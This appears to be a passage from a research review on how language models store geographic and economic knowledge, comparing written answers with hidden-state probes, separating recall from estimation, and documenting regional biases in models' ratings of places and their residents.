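Word statistics also leave part of Llama 2's performance unexplained. Its median error is less than a third of the entity vectors', even though the researcher supplied the right identity for each entity vector and Llama 2 had to infer it from the name. Llama 2 also learned from much more text, so better statistics might close the gap, or its layers might add something of a different kind. Karkada and colleagues see the same limit in their theory, which covers fixed vectors but not how a language model adapts to context. In Gemma, for example, a prompt that makes clear "May" is a month moves the word's vector back onto the circle with the other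 months.

Barenholtz proposes testing places whose described location differs from what their names suggest. Odessa, Texas, would be one example. The static vector for "Odessa" reflects text about the Black Sea port, so averaging it with the vector for "Texas" should give a location somewhere between Ukraine and America. A language model that represents the town itself should place it in Texas, at the right distance from Dallas and El Paso.

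## Economic figures: recalled from text or estimated from hidden states

A language model that gives the right unemployment rate for a county may be repeating a published figure from its training text, or estimating the rate from other things it has stored about the place. When researchers fit a formula to the model's hidden states, the formula may also have learned part of the answer from its labels. *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England working paper by Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), helps distinguish these possibilities by comparing a model's written figures with estimates from its hidden states.

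### The Bank of England experiment

The researchers collected official statistics for 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts and 244 regions of the European Union. Each set covers 7 to 13 quantities, such as population, unemployment and life expectancy. They chose figures from 2019, several years before the models' training data ends, so that the models had a chance to recall them.

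For every region and quantity, they gave Llama 3 8B the prompt "The {variable} in {region} in {year} was" and extracted the number from its completion. They also saved the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 25 of 32 and fitted a ridge regression, the penalised linear formula used in probing, to predict the true value from it. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark's bare place names, these prompts name the quantity, so the hidden state comes from the point where the model is about to write its answer. On the regional data, prompts with only the region and year gave worse estimates.

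No US state or EU country appeared in both the training and test sets. The same was true of the 12 large regions in the UK data and the 38 government districts in the German data. The formula therefore couldn't learn from some Mississippi counties that Mississippi is poor and apply this to the others.

The study scored both methods by Spearman rank correlation because some written answers were far off, even after it removed impossible ones such as unemployment above 50%.

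### Common figures and rare ones

These are the rank correlations for US counties:

| Quantity | Written answer | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Life expectancy | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Personal income per person | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Two-bedroom rent | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GDP per person | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue | 0.41 | 0.70 |
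| Population change over a year | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Llama 3 wrote the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, so it was clearly recalling published numbers. For the other quantities, its answers took only a few distinct values, often several within one state. The estimates from hidden states spread out more naturally but did not reproduce exact figures.

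The clustering suggests that the model falls back on a plausible number when it can't recall the real one. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found something similar for scholarly references. Recall improved with model size and with how often a topic appeared in the training data, and below a certain level the models fabricated references that followed a template. Many web pages give the population of Los Angeles County, but few mention the share of overdue mortgages in a rural county.

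Germany shows the same contrast. The written answers ranked districts fairly well by unemployment (0.75, against 0.83 for hidden states) but very poorly by the number of government employees (0.11, against 0.63). For UK house prices, both methods scored 0.94.

In the EU, the written answers did better than the formula on unemployment (0.88 against 0.75) and life expectancy (0.85 against 0.70). These quantities differ a lot between countries, and the formula had to predict them for countries missing from its labels. Its unemployment score ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 depending on how the researchers divided the countries.

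### How much the labels contribute

Across US counties and listed US firms, estimates from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and 70B had a Spearman correlation 0.16 higher on average than the models' written answers. The gap was larger for two smaller models.

The number of businesses has a large effect on that average, because the written answers for it were almost useless. The gap for the nine county quantities in the table is also 16 points, but it falls to 10 without the number of businesses. About 10 points is a better guide to the gap for a typical statistic.

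The comparison is also uneven, because the formula is trained on true values for thousands of counties and the written answers use none. Putting five solved examples in the prompt didn't help on average. Fine-tuning on labels greatly improved a model's written answers in Manvi and colleagues' work, but Buckmann and colleagues didn't fine-tune. They also cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who asked a language model to name features related to a quantity and write down their values for each place. An ordinary prediction model trained on those written values did about as well as a linear formula on hidden states. The advantage of hidden states may therefore come partly from the labels.

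With only 25 labelled regions or firms, the formula on hidden states beat the written answers on most quantities, by 5 points on average, and for many quantities a few dozen labels brought it close to its best score. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines a language model's equivalent sample size as the smallest number of training examples another method needs to match the model's own predictions. Compared with the formula by rank correlation, Llama 3's written answers have an equivalent sample size below 25 on most quantities.

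A formula fitted to a few dozen labels from other states contains no information about individual counties in a new state, so the information that distinguishes those counties must come from the model's weights or from the wording of their names.

The results within single states support this. In states with at least 50 counties, rankings of counties from the hidden states were usually more accurate than those from the written answers, except for population. The state's name can't explain these differences because it is the same for every county being ranked. This check wasn't possible for overdue mortgages because too few counties had data.

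### Does more reasoning close the gap?

A model whose first guess is poor may still be able to work out a better one. To test this, Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason at length before answering, on 500 regions or firms per quantity. For overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ's reasoning covered the national rate, the lingering effects of Hurricane Sandy and the county's economic troubles, which is plainly estimation. QwQ used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5.

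The extra reasoning did not improve answers consistently, but it helped substantially on the three county quantities where Qwen 2.5 was weakest. This means the model can produce some of the information missing from short answers. A linear formula on Qwen 2.5's hidden states still beat both models' written answers on most quantities.

However, hidden states don't always contain more information than the model's answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the direction in the hidden states that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. It tested 12 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge. Picking answers by this direction was less accurate than the models' own choices in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that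 invite common misconceptions, the direction was more accurate than the model's own choices for 11 of the 12 models.

The two studies are compatible. In a multiple-choice question the model only has to recognise the right answer, whereas it has to produce a county statistic digit by digit. For the county statistics that people write about most, such as population, the model's written answers were at least as accurate as the estimates from its hidden states.

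### The baselines that are missing

The Bank of England study mostly compares hidden states with written answers. It has no satellite data, so it can't show whether nightlights would rank counties by GDP or rent as well as hidden states do. In GeoLLM, nightlights did poorly on American incomes and home values, but that test used ZIP codes and a different measure.

Static word embeddings are the more important omission. The fixed vectors for the words in "Orange County, California" also reflect text about the place, and Barenholtz found that such vectors achieved more than half of Llama 2's score on world coordinates. If these vectors also ranked counties by rent, the hidden states would show little beyond word associations.

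A formula could also estimate a county's economic figures partly from location information in the hidden state, since latitude and longitude alone predicted American home values fairly well in *CartoVec*. Inferring location from a name still draws on stored knowledge, but not on knowledge of the local economy. The within-state results make a purely regional explanation less likely but don't rule out word associations.

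### Estimating a quantity without its labels

Buckmann and colleagues also tried to predict a quantity without any true values for it. They trained a small neural network on hidden states and true values for all the other quantities in a dataset. To predict rents, for example, they trained it on population, unemployment, income and so on, then gave it the hidden states from the prompts about rent. It usually did worse than the written answers. A network trained on unemployment in the UK and the EU and tested on the United States also did worse on average. The hidden states apparently don't encode a high number in the same way for every quantity.

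The method that worked adds the model's own written answers to the training data:

1. Ask the model for the rent in every county and record its answers.
2. Treat those answers as if they were true rents, and combine them with the true values of the other quantities.
3. Train the network to predict all of these values from the hidden states.
4. Use the network to predict rent again for the same counties.

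The new predictions almost always beat the written answers used to train the network, by 7.2 points of correlation on average. This is possible because the written answers contain random errors that can't be predicted from the hidden states. If Llama 3 writes the same rent for a suburb and a remote farming county, the network can still learn from other counties that hidden states like the suburb's tend to go with higher answers. The researchers kept the training short so that the network would learn the general pattern before memorising individual errors.

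This is their best evidence that hidden states contain economic information missing from the answers, since the network has no true rents to learn from. The network still needs true values for related quantities, and it can't correct an error that the written answers share. If the answers overstate every rent by 20%, its predictions will probably be too high as well, and a rank correlation won't reveal the error.

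### Filling gaps and estimating smaller areas

Statistical offices often have tables with missing entries. Buckmann and colleagues simulated this by deleting 10%, 25% or 50% of the values for one, two or five quantities, then filled the gaps with three standard methods. They repeated this with 25 extra columns for each region, made by compressing the hidden state of a prompt such as "Orange County, California in 2019". The extra columns consistently reduced the errors, by 14% on average for US counties.

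Another use is to estimate figures for small areas when figures exist only for larger ones. The researchers fitted the formula to values for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and applied it to 3,142 U.S. counties. Its estimates were more accurate than the written answers for most quantities, and also more accurate than giving every county its state's value. They did the same for 1,165 small EU regions, using 244 larger ones, and for German districts, using 38 government districts. In Germany, copying the larger area's value worked well for many quantities.

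The ranking for population was worse than chance. A state's unemployment rate is roughly an average of its counties' rates, so the same formula can work for both states and counties. But population is a total, and whatever distinguishes a populous state from a small one may have little to do with what distinguishes a populous county.

### A direct test for recall

The best way to identify a recalled figure is to check whether it exactly matches a published one. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) did this in *Same Place, Different Answer* for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In their larger experiment, they asked three OpenAI models for the population and number of housing units in 300 census tracts and the 964 block groups within them. All three models gave the county's exact 2020 population every time. But for each model and quantity, at most 3 of about 890 answers for tracts and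 at most 14 of about 2,880 for block groups matched the census exactly.

The answers also failed to add up. A tract's population is the sum of its block groups' populations, so recalled figures would agree. In a smaller experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol's block-group answers differed from its own tract answers by a median of 12.0%, while random variation between runs would explain about 5%. Some tracts consist of a single block group, so a recalled census figure would be the same under either name, but the models gave these areas populations 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called them block groups.

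GPT-6.1 Sol's median error on tract population was 15.0%, about the same as that of a regression on land area fitted to Cook County's other tracts. The prompt gave the land area, so part of the model's accuracy needed no knowledge of the neighbourhood. Raising its reasoning effort to medium or high did not clearly improve accuracy. In the larger experiment, adding up its block-group answers cut the typical tract error from about 20% to 14%, whereas averaging 12 answers to the question about the tract barely changed it. So the written answers, too, can contain more information than one direct question brings out.

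### Were the earlier results recall?

*Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a framework for using these models in economics, found that they appear to have been trained on economic datasets. They may therefore be recalling figures that have been published in text.

Recall is most plausible for GeoLLM's American tasks, because public web pages list population and income by ZIP code, but there is evidence against it as the main explanation. GeoLLM's example prompt for Manhattan gives an address and nearby places but no ZIP code, so a model would have to infer the code, recall the figure and convert it to a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. Even slightly outdated figures would rank ZIP codes almost perfectly, yet GPT-3.5's r² was only 0.55 for mean income and 0.70 for population. Recall could explain more of its 0.87 on home values. However, Llama 3 ranked UK districts by house price with a correlation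 of 0.94 without any labels, which suggests that a model can estimate prices well from what it knows of a town's reputation.

Shah and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since much newer models recalled almost no tract figures. But they didn't test ZIP codes, which appear in far more web text than tract numbers. Asking a model for the populations of a few thousand ZIP codes and counting exact matches would easily settle the question.

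Recall can explain much less of GeoLLM's results for African villages and for 1 km squares of the world population grid, because hardly any text gives a figure for each village or square. Those results come from a mix of estimation and training labels that varies by task. The labels account for most of the score on women's body mass index, while the model's weights account for most of GPT-3.5's lead on world population density.

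Llama 4 Maverick's descriptions of African neighbourhoods are probably estimates too, apart from any regional averages recalled from survey reports. LLMGeovec's prompts never mention the quantity being predicted, so the model is unlikely to have recalled a specific figure, but the formulas were fitted to tens of thousands of labels.

Coordinates are a mixed case. Wikipedia gives the latitude and longitude of many places on Gurnee and Tegmark's list, so a model that states them may be recalling memorized text. Their probe, however, reads the hidden state of a model that has not yet been asked for coordinates.

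Local labels still matter for practical use. *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026) compared language models given no labels to standard methods trained on local data, using four measures of neighbourhood mobility. In Atlanta, depending on the measure, the best language model was right 43% to 56% of the time, and the best locally trained method was right 59% to 71% of the time.

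## Where the stored knowledge is thin or skewed

Scores averaged over thousands of places can hide regions where a model does badly. GeoLLM found modest gaps between regions. On a scale from 0.0 to 9.9, the model's average error was 0.94 points in densely populated places and 1.09 in sparsely populated ones, and 0.88 in richer places and 0.98 in poorer ones. The knowledge stored in the model's weights may be more uneven than these gaps suggest, because fine-tuning on labels from around the world can correct some of the skew.

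### Why knowledge from web text is uneven

A model stores best what its training text repeats, and people have written far more about some places than others. Stillman and Kruspe cite an estimate that 18.7% of Common Crawl, a web archive widely used in pretraining, contains geographic information such as addresses and coordinates. Geographic information is therefore common online, but Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap cover the world unevenly, and location-tagged social media posts come mostly from cities and wealthy areas. GeoLLM builds its prompts from OpenStreetMap data, so a poorly mapped district has a less informative prompt, and the model also stores less about it.

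*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham) cites a finding that 93% of the training data for an earlier GPT model was in English. Small languages, oral traditions and paywalled local archives are poorly represented in such data, a problem the paper calls availability bias.

The content of the training text matters as well as the amount. When Kerche and colleagues had a ChatGPT model compare countries, Iran ranked first for poetry, which they attribute to a few famous associations such as Rumi and Hafez. Thin coverage can therefore raise a place's ranking as well as lower it. This is an interpretation of the rankings, because the researchers couldn't inspect the training data.

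### Rating places without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can hide a skew already in a model's weights or add one from the training labels. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, avoided both problems by asking five models to rate places with no training labels or solved examples. They chose 2,000 locations, favouring populated areas but still covering the map. Chat models rarely answered the GeoLLM prompt on its own, so the researchers added three sentences before it, telling the model that the place was a random sample from all populated places on Earth, that the rating should be relative to the others, and that the reply should contain only the rating.

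They computed the rating in two ways. The simpler one takes the model's most probable answer. The other averages the possible first digits, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 7.4. This separates places that would otherwise all score 7.

Without examples, a model can't tie an answer such as 5.1 to a real value, so the study used Spearman rank correlation, which compares only the order of the answers. Using a weighted average raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on population density from 0.76 to 0.84. The highest score on any topic was 0.89, for GPT-3.5 on average temperature. On population density, GPT-4 Turbo reached a squared correlation (r²) of 0.70 with no labels, while GPT-3.5 needed 1,000 labels to reach 0.73. Training labels can't explain GPT-4 Turbo's result, though the spacing of places in the prompt still helped.

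The models' errors had a regional pattern, which the researchers describe as not severe. The models ranked places in Africa and India too low for population density, and underdeveloped regions too high for the share of built-up land. They also ranked infant mortality too low in South and South-East Asia. An agency that allocated vaccines by these density ratings would send too few to Africa and India. Labelled data from those regions could correct ratings that are uniformly too high or too low, but not a wrong order among neighbouring districts.

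### Ratings of the people who live there

Manvi and colleagues also asked the models to rate each place's residents for likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They argue that an unbiased model would rate every place the same, rate at random or decline to answer.

The models' ratings of places rose with the infant survival rate, a proxy for living conditions. The correlation reached 0.70 for GPT-3.5's ratings of intelligence. Infant survival predicted the ratings better than population density, built-up land or night lights did. The control questions covered things that should hardly depend on location, such as body temperature and the nitrogen content of the air. The models showed little agreement on those, so the prompt alone doesn't produce the pattern.

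To compare models, the researchers defined a bias score:

B = ρ × MAD × a²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their own mean, and a is the share of questions that the model answered. These are the figures for intelligence, using each model's most probable rating, with the average score over all five qualities in the last column:

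| Model | Correlation with infant survival | Spread of ratings (MAD) | Share answered | Bias score, intelligence | Bias score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

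Mixtral's refusals more than halve its score on intelligence, which would have been 0.42 if it had answered every question and followed the same pattern. GPT-4 Turbo scores almost zero because it gave nearly every place the same rating, although its weighted averages had a correlation of 0.59 with infant survival. Llama 2 also did worst on most of the topics that have true values, so its low score may partly reflect how little its ratings depended on place.

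The same preferences appeared in more ordinary questions. When asked through the ChatGPT website whether to visit Africa or Europe for various purposes, GPT-3.5 chose Africa 30 times out of 30 for safaris, wildlife and deserts, and 0 out of 50 for meeting likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people.

Kerche and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, putting 20.3 million forced choices to GPT-4o mini, such as whether Germany or Brazil was safer. They asked about every pair in both orders and gave a place a point only if the model picked it both times. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries to rank above the middle of the table for "smarter". In London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the model tended to rank neighbourhoods higher for beautiful people if they had more white or affluent residents.

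Forced choices make a model look more opinionated than it would in conversation, where it usually hedges. Ties and refusals made up about 16% of the country comparisons. They were most common for insults such as stupidity and least common for topics such as safety and political stability, where a user might reasonably expect a factual answer. Users can't tell from the reply how much of it reflects a country's reputation.

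### Facts about countries

Ratings are rough, so a gap between regions could come from how a model handles the scale. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models for published figures instead. They put 2,225 questions to each model, covering 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and access to electricity, for about 200 countries. They scored each answer by its absolute relative error, which is the absolute difference between the answer and the true value, divided by the larger of the two. If the true value is 10, an answer of 8 has an error of 0.2.

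| Group of countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

The 15 countries with the largest errors were all low-income and the 15 with the smallest were all high-income. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and nearly all the gaps were much larger than those between random groups of countries.

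Some of the gap may come from how error is measured. Carbon dioxide emissions per person, one of the statistics with the widest gaps, are close to zero in the poorest countries, so a small miss there is a large relative error. That can't explain all of the gap, because the income groups fell in much the same order on most of the other statistics.

Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the amount of training text plays a large role in the differences in error between countries, but they leave the question open. A country's error had little relation to its population or total GDP. The strongest correlation was with GDP per worker, at −0.40. The World Bank publishes its figures for nearly every country in the same form, and the models probably trained on some of them. But if recall depends on repetition, as *Predictable Confabulations* found, one appearance in a World Bank table may not be enough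 for a model to recall a figure.

Models can do better on national statistics by looking them up. When Cohere's model could search the web, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and its gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Search helps much less with a village that nobody has published anything about.

### What later models have changed

Newer models have more geographic knowledge, but the gaps remain. Llama 3.1 8B, which did best in Stillman and Kruspe's test of naming the country at random coordinates, was right for an average of 13.3 of 20 points in Europe and 3.3 of 20 in Africa. It named the right continent for 15.7 of the 20 African points, so it has some coarse knowledge of African geography.

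*NaijaFacts* (2026) tested eight models, including some of the largest, and found them about 30 points less accurate on Nigeria than on the United Kingdom and the United States, even in English. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points for the UK and the US but only 9 for Nigeria, where accuracy was already lower. *ListQA* (2026), a test with questions whose answers are lists, found the worst results on Africa and Asia across model families and sizes. Models did well on South America, so income alone doesn't explain the ranking, although few of the questions were about that continent.

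The closest follow-up to the 2024 ratings is *Seeing Is Locating*, which used the same 2,000 places and a similar prompt. It tested two recent open models and six "decision models", which give a probability to each possible answer instead of writing text. These are the best rank correlations in each study, with the full prompt:

| Topic | Best model, 2024 | Best model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 0.89 | 0.97 |
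| Annual rainfall | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Infant mortality | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Night light | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Population density | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Share of built-up land | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The comparison is loose because the later study corrected some of the true values and its open models are fairly small. Still, most of the gains are in quantities that vary smoothly across whole regions. There was no gain in population density or built-up land, which can change completely within a few kilometres.

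The ratings of residents didn't improve in the same way. All six decision models gave lower ratings on all five qualities to places with worse living conditions. The most biased model had a bias score of 0.84 on intelligence, compared with 0.54 for Gemini Pro in 2024. The two ordinary open models scored 0.50 and 0.73, so the decision models probably inherited most of the bias from models like these.

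GPT-6 Luna rated almost every place about 5.0 for intelligence, which gave it an unusually low bias score of 0.05, but the tiny differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality. In a test on 500 places, the correlation was −0.62 when the prompt gave the address. Sorting places by these ratings would therefore reproduce the biased order. *Seeing Is Locating* recommends reading the bias score together with the correlation.

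*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 neutral questions that forced a choice between regions, and scored how often each model showed a preference. Scores ranged from 9.5 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study suggests that training after pretraining may explain the lower scores. GPT-6 Luna's ratings suggest that such training can stop a model from voicing a preference without removing the association from its weights.

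### Detail within cities

Stored knowledge is also thin at fine scales, even for rich cities. Much more text exists about New York than about Lagos, but hardly any of it distinguishes one block from the next. This may partly explain Llama 2's low probe scores on New York City names.

A model can score well nationally without predicting differences within cities. Suppose homes average $200,000 in one city and $800,000 in another, and in each city half the neighbourhoods are $50,000 above the average and half are $50,000 below. A model that always answers with the city's average has an explained variance (R²) of 0.97 over both cities and 0 within either one. Differences between cities may account for much of GPT-3.5's r² of 0.87 on American home values.

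*CityLens* (Liu, Pang et al., 2025) tested 17 models that accept both images and text, using a benchmark that covers 17 cities and 11 quantities, including house prices, violent crime and life expectancy. For each neighbourhood, a model received one satellite image and ten street photographs, then estimated the quantity directly or on GeoLLM's scale. Most R² scores were low or negative. Many estimates clustered around the city's average or covered only a narrow range, as they would if the models had stored rough information about a city but couldn't tell its neighbourhoods apart.

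The models had pictures, so the poor results may come as much from poor use of the images as from flaws in stored knowledge. In one experiment on house prices, Llama 4 Maverick often declined to answer when it had only the coordinates and address. Its estimates improved as it received street photographs.

Liu and colleagues also had models score visible features of the street, such as greenery and building fronts, and fitted a formula to predict the true values from those scores. This worked better for things a camera can see, with a best R² of 0.59 for building height and 0.26 for life expectancy. For GDP, R² was above 0.43 in Shanghai, San Francisco and São Paulo and near zero or negative in Mumbai and Moscow. The researchers suggest this could be because rich and poor live closer together in some cities, or because the photographs there were worse.

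Fine-tuning helped a great deal. A small Qwen model reached 0.87 on building height and 0.44 on the share of residents with a degree. The training and test data came from the same collection, so these scores don't show how well the model would do in a new city. Without local labels, a planner can use a language model to compare cities, but shouldn't use it to choose which neighbourhoods get a clinic.

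### How the skew differs from that of nightlights

A satellite measures light the same way over a village in Chad as over a suburb of Paris, whether or not anyone has written about either. Nightlights can also be misleading, as with unlit villages and gas flares, but a user can often identify these cases in the image. A language model's estimate doesn't show whether it is based on many articles about the place or on the region's reputation.

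A satellite image has a date, but a language model's knowledge can be older than its release date suggests. In WorldBench, 13 of the 20 models, all released in 2023, matched the figures for 2021 better than those for any other year. After a war or a flood, new images can show that a town has gone dark, while a model trained before the event still describes the town as it was.

Neither language models nor satellite nightlights can rank the poorest villages well when mapping poverty, because these villages tend to have little light and little text written about them. Elsewhere the two methods' errors have different causes, which is one reason to combine them. Large differences between their estimates also help show where to send surveyors.

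Agreement between several language models is much less reassuring, because they were trained on much of the same text and made many of the same mistakes in the 2024 study. An agency with survey data from even a few dozen villages in the country of interest can learn more by checking the estimates against that data, separately for towns and remote areas, than from any worldwide score.
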